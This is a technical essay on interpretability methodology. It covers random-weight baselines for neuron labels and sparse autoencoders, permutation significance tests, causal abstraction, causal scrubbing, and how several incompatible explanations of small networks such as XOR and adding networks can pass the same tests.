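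The difference between the control and the other versions suggests that the autoencoders are finding regularity in the input. A random network still receives the same embedding each time the word "tasks" appears, and much of that regularity survives the random layers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "tasks". One feature of an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A label naming the word would have been correct, even though the network had no information about what the word meant.

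This weakens the comparison with the salmon. These features do respond to particular words, whereas the salmon's brain was not responding to the pictures, and Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may faithfully capture the simple computation a random network performs. The finding shows that a high average score is not evidence that the network learned anything. It doesn't show that high-scoring labels are false. The result therefore matters for someone who claims to have found a concept the network acquired in training, but not for someone who claims only that "this feature is active on the word 'tasks'".

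Some labels were also bad. A feature in one fully randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for individuals or entities that have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, while in randomised models it stayed low. Only the trained models had accurately labelled features that were active on many different tokens. Averaging the label scores hides these features among those that respond to a single word.

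Earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores clearly separated trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the first result fits their own, since the gap was wider in their small models. They argue that useful concepts in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are. If they are right, the random baseline will be hardest to beat on ordinary text, where most labelling is done.

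### Random parts in the autoencoder

Researchers can also randomize part of the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze either the encoder, which determines how active each feature is on an input, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions, at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

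They then had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each autoencoder and predict which of 100 passages activated each one. In their headline comparison, accuracy averaged 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. But the 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen version, whose encoder was free to learn, and the encoder determines the activations that a label describes. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The result is therefore strong evidence that one can infer little about a feature's direction from a good label score, but much weaker evidence that random activation patterns are as easy to label as learned ones.

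That 30% is still surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the autoencoders are so large. The ones for Gemma had 73,728 features, and with that many, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues saw this when they picked the single feature that best predicted a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. These features had an average accuracy of 0.70 with an ordinary autoencoder, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

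The versions differed more on a test that swaps features to change facts about a city, as in the RAVEL benchmark. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72, soft-frozen ones 0.73 and fully frozen ones only about 0.6, on a scale where changing nothing scores roughly 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. They present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They think a new design would have better evidence behind it if it clearly beat the frozen versions.

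### A significance test for explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make such comparisons routine. A researcher applies the same method to the real network and to $B$ randomised copies, and records how well the explanation fits each time. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the fit for the real network and $T^{(b)}$ the fit for copy $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

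A small $\hat p$ means random networks rarely do as well. The smallest possible value is 0.048 with 20 copies, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.0099 with 100 copies.

The paper tries this on linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Probes on a trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. In the third test, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the network seems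 to have learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain.

BERT's other layers can still contain information about parts of speech despite these results, because much of it is already present in the tokens and random layers pass it on. The choice of random copy therefore has to suit the claim. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Huang and colleagues used randomly paired labels, which are a much easier baseline to beat, and beating it doesn't show that OpenAI's labels describe something the model learned.

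The large number of neurons creates a difficulty for labelling that the probing experiments don't have. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 random copies, a neuron could pass only if no more than five were tested. Giving each of the 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's release a chance of passing would require more than six million random copies. Pooling the neurons within each random copy would greatly reduce this number, but it assumes that the neurons are interchangeable.

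Other proposed tests need no random networks. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for neurons tied to single concepts in models of tabular data, measures how unusual a neuron's match with a concept is compared with other neurons' matches, and how far the neuron favours that concept over others. It then applies a Bonferroni correction to the two results. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) allows some false findings but controls their share. It compares each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the task. The paper notes that a feature can have an excellent label and still be related to the task only by coincidence.

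*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues against waiting for better methods instead of adding statistics to the current ones, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on how powerful a probe can be, are themselves statistical remedies introduced case by case. It also argues that engineers who judge explanations by their usefulness can still get spurious ones if nobody runs the benchmark on a random network. But it exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. This exemption would cover labels that only help researchers choose which neurons to investigate, but not a label reported as a finding.

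## Requiring an explanation to match the network's causal structure

A neuron label reliably describes when the neuron is active if it correlates highly with the neuron's activity on a properly weighted sample, holds for several collections of text, and fits the neuron far better than any label fits a neuron in a random network. Whether the label also explains anything depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have disagreed about since the 1940s.

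### Laws, statistics and causes

In 1948 Carl Hempel proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, a metal rod expands when heated because all metals do. Counterexamples soon followed. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Räz (2024) writes in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that no later theory has won general agreement either. He uses a working definition, that a scientific explanation answers a why-question.

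Wesley Salmon's 1971 account of explanation replaced laws with statistical relevance. In the simple form that Ayonrinde and Jaburi give, X explains Y if and only if $P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$. This definition is too broad because it would let shark attacks explain ice cream sales. Both are more common in hot weather, but increasing the number of shark attacks would not increase ice cream sales.

Causal accounts of explanation rule out the shark example. For James Woodward, a cause is something we could change to change the effect. Mechanists such as Carl Craver also want an explanation to describe the system's parts, how they are organised, and how they produce the effect together. They would explain the rod's expansion by saying that heat makes its atoms vibrate more and move further apart.

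A tiny network shows where neuron labels fall. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that takes three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

$$u_1 = x + y, \qquad u_2 = x + y + z, \qquad u_3 = z .$$

The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output simply copies $u_2$.

The label "sum of the first two digits" predicts $u_1$ perfectly. The unit is also statistically relevant to the output. If the digits are random, the output is 27 once in 1,000 times, but once in 10 when $u_1$ is 18. By the 1971 criterion, $u_1$ therefore helps explain the output. But we could set $u_1$ to any number without changing the output, so by Woodward's criterion it explains nothing about the output.

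The label does identify a cause of the activation, because changing $x$ or $y$ changes $u_1$. Real labels can fail even at this, as when a neuron labeled "lung opacity" responds to one hospital's markings. But the label doesn't describe the activation's effects on the rest of the network, which is a larger problem because people mostly read labels to find out why a model behaves as it does.

The gap also appears outside toy examples. Hayne and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, switched off groups of units in four image classifiers. The units that probes had identified as informative were only weakly related to the units whose removal hurt performance.

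Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. Researchers can set any unit to any value and rerun the network exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or a brain, so they have less excuse for stopping at correlations. This is a reason to require causal explanations of networks, even though Räz points out that some good explanations are structural, statistical or mathematical, and even if scientists in other fields manage without an agreed definition of explanation.

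### Causal abstraction

In one sense, a network's weights are already a complete causal explanation of it, since they determine everything it does, but nobody can understand the explanation in that form. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

Their answer compares two causal models, the network $L$ and a simpler model $H$. An alignment assigns each variable in $H$ its own group of units in $L$, along with a rule for reading the variable's value from those units. It ignores any units left over. $H$ is then an abstraction of $L$ if

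$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that the alignment covers. Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that all the variables take after an intervention, $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the state of the network into the variables of $H$. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model.

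A natural hypothesis is that the adding network first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$. We align $S$ with $u_1$ and $z$ with $u_3$, and test the alignment with interchange interventions, which set a unit to the value it had on another input. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the simple model, $S$ changes from 3 to 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. The network should therefore also output 12 when we run it on (1, 2, 3) with $u_1$ taken from the run on (4, 5, 6).

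It outputs 6, because nothing downstream uses $u_1$. Now suppose a second network has the same hidden units but output weights of (1, 0, 1), so it adds $u_1$ and $u_3$.

| Run | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Simple model | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 15 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with $u_1$ from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

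The second network passes this test. It would also pass for all the other million pairs of base and source inputs, and for swaps of $u_3$, so the simple model is an abstraction of it. But the two networks have identical hidden activations and outputs on ordinary inputs, so a score that compares labels with activations must rate them the same, however well someone chooses the formula and the sample.

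Interventions that only measure how much a unit matters would also miss what the unit computes. Geiger and colleagues describe another network, which adds four digits by using one unit to add the first pair and another to add the second. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), integrated gradients, a standard method for dividing credit for an output, gives each unit a score of 7. The equal scores don't reveal that the units add different pairs of digits.

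The same team tried the method on a BERT model that judges how the meanings of two sentences are related, for sentences containing words such as "every" and "not every". BERT was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly matched the logical algorithm behind the correct answers, while the older network showed no such structure. Testing one hypothesis about BERT on this one task took 154 experiments, which averaged more than an hour each. That is a lot of work compared with using a pipeline that labels a neuron for five cents.

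Under this definition, the label "days of the week" is incomplete. It names a variable and suggests reading it from whether the neuron is active, but it doesn't give a simple model that contains the variable. Someone has to add what the network does with the information, such as naming the day after Wednesday. Huang and colleagues had to supply such tasks themselves before they could test OpenAI's labels causally.

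The definition also affects how specific a label should be. Geiger and colleagues borrow the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked at a target because it was crimson is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Likewise, "Tuesday" is a misleading explanation of a neuron's effect if the rest of the network treats every weekday the same.

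The variables also don't have to line up with single neurons. A network could store $x + y$ and $z$ as two directions across a pair of units, in which case each direction would pass a swap test but neither unit would pass by itself. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes have the same relation (equal or unequal). No algorithm is apparent from its weights, but a simple one matches the network after a learned rotation of its hidden activations. Sparse autoencoders also translate a layer into new units, but the translation would be exact only if they rebuilt the activations perfectly, which they never do in practice.

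Real networks seldom match an algorithm exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the simple model give the same output. Mueller and colleagues use it as their measure of faithfulness. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), simple causal models were only partly faithful even to a GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. To improve the match, the paper combines several simple models and uses different ones for different inputs.

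### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a similar kind of hypothesis by replacing activations that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, then checking that the network's behaviour stays the same. An interchange intervention, by contrast, usually checks that the output changes as predicted.

Suppose the hypothesis is again that $u_1$ supplies $x + y$, $u_3$ supplies $z$ and $u_2$ is irrelevant. On the input (1, 2, 3), we may replace $u_1$ with its value on any input whose first two digits add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). We may take the value of $u_3$ from any input that ends in 3, and the value of $u_2$ from any input, such as (9, 9, 9). The second network still outputs 6, but the first outputs 27, which refutes the hypothesis for the first network. In a deep network, the procedure makes these replacements backwards through every connection,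 and the score is the share of the original performance that remains.

Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues a repeated pattern and how another network classifies sequences of parentheses. The method is a much harder test than predicting activations, because the network's performance will normally drop if the hypothesis omits something the network depends on.

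However, scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that adds too much detail. Someone might claim that $u_1$ in the second network stores $x$ and $y$ separately. Scrubbing would then replace $u_1$ only with its value on inputs that have the same $x$ and the same $y$, so nothing would change and the claim would pass. The claim is false because $u_1$ is 9 for both (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6). Strict causal abstraction rejects it because no rule can recover the two digits from $u_1$. According to Geiger and colleagues, the methods differ because scrubbing uses the simple model only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it.

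### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition

Most of this work offers tests of an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to say what those tests are for. They hold that a trained network which generalises to new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and see the researcher's job as recovering it.

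This lets them separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. "Add the first two digits, then add the third" is behaviourally faithful to both adding networks, and so is "add the last two digits, then add the first". Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps in between to match. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ on a data distribution $D$ to the extent that

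$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i, \text{ for inputs from } D,$$

where $s_i$ is what $E$ gives for the activations at layer $i$ and $x_i$ is what $M$ actually computes there.

As worded, the formula is too weak. One explanation of the first adding network is "the hidden layer computes $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$, and the output adds the first and third of these". This matches the hidden activations and the output exactly on every input, but the network really copies its second unit, so the explanation has the wrong causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer in their discussion, where they require the causal structure of $E$ to match that of $M$ at each stage. That version excludes the wrong explanation, but checking it requires intervening on the network rather than only observing it run on data from $D$.

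They also set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies networks' internal workings.

The explanation must be model-level, meaning it is about the network itself and not a larger system that includes tools, prompts and sampling. "Days of the week" easily meets this condition.

An explanation must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this requirement, even if it is coherent, because the aether does not exist. The neuron in our example exists, but it is less clear that the network has anything corresponding to "days of the week". If the neuron is polysemantic, the label may describe one part of a mixture that the network never treats as a unit.

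An explanation must be causal-mechanistic, giving a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. The weekday label fails this condition because it doesn't describe how earlier layers detect a weekday or what later layers do with that information.

Finally, an explanation must be falsifiable. "Days of the week" meets this requirement once someone has specified which strings it covers, as Huang and colleagues did, but a label such as "words related to schedules" barely meets it.

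The third condition would exclude much more than neuron labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow meaning of "mechanistic", which requires some claim about causes inside the network, from an even narrower one, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. Correlating activations with inputs meets neither requirement. But the complete-path requirement would also exclude most early work in mechanistic interpretability, including the discovery of induction heads, the parts that let a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". That work identified a real mechanism without explaining how the model recognises a repeating pattern. The complete-path requirement is therefore probably better as a description of a finished explanation than as a minimum requirement for research, since researchers have to find individual mechanisms before they can work out how they connect.

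### When an activation represents something

A label such as "days of the week" also implies that the neuron represents weekdays. For this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations $h(x)$ represents a property $Z$ if it meets all of them:

- **Information.** The activations carry enough information about $Z$ (formally, the mutual information $I(h(x); Z)$ is high enough) for a probe to predict $Z$ from them.
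- **Use.** The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** Inserting activations from an input that has $Z$ into a run on one that lacks it makes the network more likely to treat the second input as having $Z$.

The last criterion is included because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. For example, a fuel gauge represents the level in the tank partly because a stuck needle would mislead the driver.

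The two adding networks differ on exactly these points. The last column shows where a typical neuron label with a high simulation score stands on each.

| Criterion | $u_1$ in the first network | $u_1$ in the second network | High-scoring neuron label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Met | Met | Usually met, with many errors |
| Use | Not met | Met | Not shown by the score |
| Misrepresentation | Not met | Met | Not shown by the score |

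A simulation score is evidence only about information. Single neurons have done poorly on the other two. In tests by Huang and colleagues and by Puri and colleagues, changing one neuron had little or none of the effect expected from its label.

The networks may still represent weekdays or numbers despite these results, because the criteria apply to patterns of activation. A pattern across hundreds of neurons may meet all three criteria even if each neuron in it meets only the first.

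### How close a match has to be

Explanatory faithfulness holds "to the extent that" activations "closely match", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no neutral standard of closeness exists. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one must also choose a metric to define precision. Someone who wants a safety guarantee needs a closer match than someone who wants to steer the model roughly. Geiger and colleagues concede the same about causal abstraction, where a graded score depends on how one measures the distance between two states, which interventions one tries, and how one averages the results.

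These choices can greatly change the accuracy measured for a false claim, such as the claim that $u_1$ supplies $x + y$ to the output of the first network. After a swap, the simple model's answer agrees with the network's only if the two inputs have the same $x + y$. For randomly chosen inputs, that gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 6.7%. The accuracy rises to 44% if we count answers within 3 of each other as a match. If the base and source are always the same input, it is 100%, because the swap does nothing. A reported accuracy therefore means little without a list of the interventions used to measure it.

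The definition of faithfulness is incomplete until someone chooses the precision, the metric and the interventions. A reader can object to these choices, but once they are fixed, the result is a fact about the network rather than a matter of taste.

The layer-by-layer formula also leaves out the choice of how to translate between a layer and the explanation's variables. Comparing $s_i$ with $x_i$ requires this translation because a layer of a language model holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, while an explanation may contain only a variable such as "the day is Tuesday". Causal abstraction states its translation explicitly, as $\tau$.

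A complete printout of the network's computation would also rank highest if explanations were judged on faithfulness alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and reject it because it is neither concise nor illuminating, so they need another standard to choose between faithful explanations.

Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), looks for one in the philosophy of science. It collects the virtues that four traditions look for in a theory (the Bayesian, Thomas Kuhn's, David Deutsch's and the nomological, which emphasizes laws) and uses them to compare four interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis. It finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation (accounting for several observations together) and general principles. Neuron labels are an extreme case, because a catalogue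 of 300,000 separate labels contains no general principle and knowing one label doesn't help in working out the next. Valuing general principles also partly restores Hempel's demand for laws, which a purely causal definition had dropped.

### Whether there is an ideal explanation to match

The definition measures explanations against an ur-explanation that nobody has observed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend its existence with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam and others used to defend belief in electrons and other unobservable things. The argument is that scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong, so the theories are probably roughly right and the things they describe probably exist.

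Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice, first with the network in place of the theory. Networks predict new data extremely well, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. The second time, the researcher's explanation takes the place of the theory. If it successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations meet the three criteria for representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

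The first step supports the claim that successful networks contain some structure worth finding, but it doesn't show what form that structure takes. The two adding networks are equally successful, and neither succeeds by luck, but different units do the addition in each. A network might also succeed through a large collection of rough rules with no compact summary, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics".

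Heap and colleagues found that neuron labels can predict activations well even in networks with random weights, so for these labels the second step has to rely on its causal half. Requiring activations to pass the tests of use and misrepresentation helps guard against this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suspect that the statistical tests people now run on such explanations are much too weak to establish explanatory faithfulness.

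Even a real ur-explanation might be no use to us, because the network could depend on concepts that people cannot grasp, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. They call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true. They offer no argument that it is true, and invite others to prove or refute it.

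The boldest claim in their paper, published in conference proceedings in October 2025, is that the ur-explanation is unique. The no-miracles argument does little to support this claim, because one explanation's success would be no more miraculous if a different explanation also succeeded.

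## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a trained network has only one ideal explanation. Nobody can check this on a language model, because it has too many possible explanations to list. The check is possible on a network with half a dozen neurons, and when Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they found that thousands of explanations of the same network can pass the field's usual tests.

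### Identifiability

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If we can measure only the sum of two numbers, neither number is identifiable, however much data we collect. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable under a set of criteria if it is the only one that meets them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formula. A researcher first chooses which explanations to allow, which questions they should answer, and how to measure a wrong answer. A typical question is "what would the network output if this neuron were set to 1?" The error of an explanation $e$ is then

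$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(N), S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that follows from the explanation, and $D$ measures the difference. The explanation is identifiable if only one $e$ has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher agreed in advance to ignore. If several are tied, running the same tests on more inputs won't separate them.

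Two explanations of the same thing are often compatible. A car may fail to start because its battery is flat and also because the driver left the lights on. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

### Two algorithms in one network

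A small invented network shows how this can happen. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. There are at least two ways to do this:

- **At least one, but not both.** Work out $S$ = "$A$ or $B$" and $T$ = "$A$ and $B$", then answer "$S$ and not $T$".
- **One alone, or the other alone.** Work out $U$ = "$A$ without $B$" and $V$ = "$B$ without $A$", then answer "$U$ or $V$".

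The network has four hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = A, \qquad h_2 = B, \qquad h_3 = h_4 = \max(0, A + B - 1),$$

and its output is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$, where any positive number means "true".

| Input $(A, B)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

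We fit the first algorithm by reading $S$ from $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, and $T$ from $h_3$ and $h_4$. We fit the second by reading $U$ from $h_1$ and $h_3$, and $V$ from $h_2$ and $h_4$.

Both fits pass every interchange intervention. For example, run the network on (1, 1) but take $T$ from (0, 0). The hidden activations become (1, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 2, so the answer is "true", as the first algorithm predicts for "at least one" without "both". Now run it on (1, 1) again but take $U$ from (1, 0). The activations become (1, 1, 0, 1) and the output is 1, which is what the second algorithm predicts when $U$ is true. The other swaps work too, because we can group the sum either way:

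$$(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4) = (h_1 - h_3) + (h_2 - h_4).$$

The explanations give $h_3$ different roles. In one, it is half of a detector for "both", and in the other, it cancels $h_1$ when $B$ is also 1. The label "both inputs are 1" is correct for $h_3$ in either case, so a neuron can have a single correct label but two accounts of its role.

Anyone who wants an explanation shorter than a full description of the four neurons still has to choose between these two. Both follow from the full description, and are arguably compatible in that sense, but that description is just the network written out.

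### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The team found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 interpretations, an average of 536 per circuit.

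The algorithm-first strategy uses interchange interventions to find neurons that could hold a given algorithm's variables. The team tried only two algorithms, essentially the two above. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

There are so many interpretations partly because the choice of cut-off can change which logic gate a neuron counts as. A neuron that computes $A + B$ is an OR gate if any activation above 0 counts as "true", and an AND gate if only activations above 1 count. Neuron labels have the same weakness whenever someone has to choose the cut-off above which a neuron counts as active.

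Some of the counted explanations hardly differ. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas and found that four fitted, in 12 placements. All four are versions of "at least one, but not both". Two differ only in which state of each neuron counts as "true", and the other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. The raw counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement, although the two algorithms that fitted the first network are different.

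The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

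Results from language models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input text while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different parts but were functionally interchangeable, a fairly mild form of the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices an analyst has to make, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups it studied. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

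Researchers have also published conflicting explanations unintentionally. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with two teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations appeared valid.

### When the mapping can be anything

In the XOR example, each variable is read directly from a few neurons. Causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on a network match interventions on a simpler algorithm, also lets researchers translate the activations into new coordinates first. They usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations, though the definition doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

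Let $\phi$ be any reversible translation of a layer's activations. To swap a variable, we translate the activations from both inputs, exchange the part that holds the variable, and translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}), \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some choice of $\phi$ makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention. The theorem has five conditions:

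1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition means that different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, so $\phi$ can work like a giant lookup table that lists the algorithm's variables for each input. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can output activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Because the translation itself carries out the algorithm, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

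The theorem only guarantees that such a translation exists, so the team also tried to learn one. They used a small network that classified whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear translations, the accuracy of two candidate algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With a flexible non-linear translation, their accuracy was near-perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights. A third algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, probably because even the flexible one wasn't powerful enough.

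In the second task, the model completes sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which represents the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues fit it perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because those models fail its fifth condition. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the translation's training data, so the translation had not learned a general rule.

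Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps makes it possible again for an explanation to fail. In the largest, 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and approached 100% only when the model was fully trained. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also limits how much the linear maps can amplify a signal, which should stop them from relying on weak signals that the network may never use.

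A linear restriction is only justified if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that do not, though according to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. The paper also connects the theorem to the philosopher John Searle's older argument that, under a loose enough mapping, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

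Where linearity is in doubt, Sutter and colleagues suggest weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity, but they know of no principled way to do so. Testing the translation on new names, or comparing the result with a random network, would at least expose the failures they found. But none of these remedies guarantees a unique explanation, because the two XOR algorithms fit the four-neuron network without any translation.

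### Tightening the criteria

One response is to add criteria until only one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the obvious candidate, could not single out one explanation in their networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of incompatible explanations that pass the same tests. Two neurons, $P$ and $Q$, both copy the input $X$, and the network outputs 1 if either is active. A circuit containing only $P$ matches the network's output for every input, and so does a circuit containing only $Q$. The two circuits are equally simple, and swapping the neurons leaves the network unchanged, so no general preference can choose between them. Testing what happens when we change a neuron directly can help. If we set $P$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $Q$ outputs 0. Only the circuit with both neurons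 matches the network under every such change.

As long as some explanation answers everything correctly, adding questions can't increase the number of perfect explanations, but it can remove all the useful ones. In the four-neuron XOR network, for example, neither algorithm predicts what happens when $h_3$ alone changes, because each treats $h_3$ as part of a pair. If we add that question, only the full description of the network passes.

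Stricter criteria may also reject every explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across examples of a task and different from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits built from large components were consistent but much the same for every task, while those built from neurons were specific to the task but varied across examples.

*Evaluating Explanations* recommends choosing between rivals by their simplicity, by how well they predict new data, and by whether they are "hard to vary". An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit improves

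$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k(E)$ is its complexity. Several rivals can meet this condition at once, just as a landscape can have several peaks. Success on new data seems more likely to separate them.

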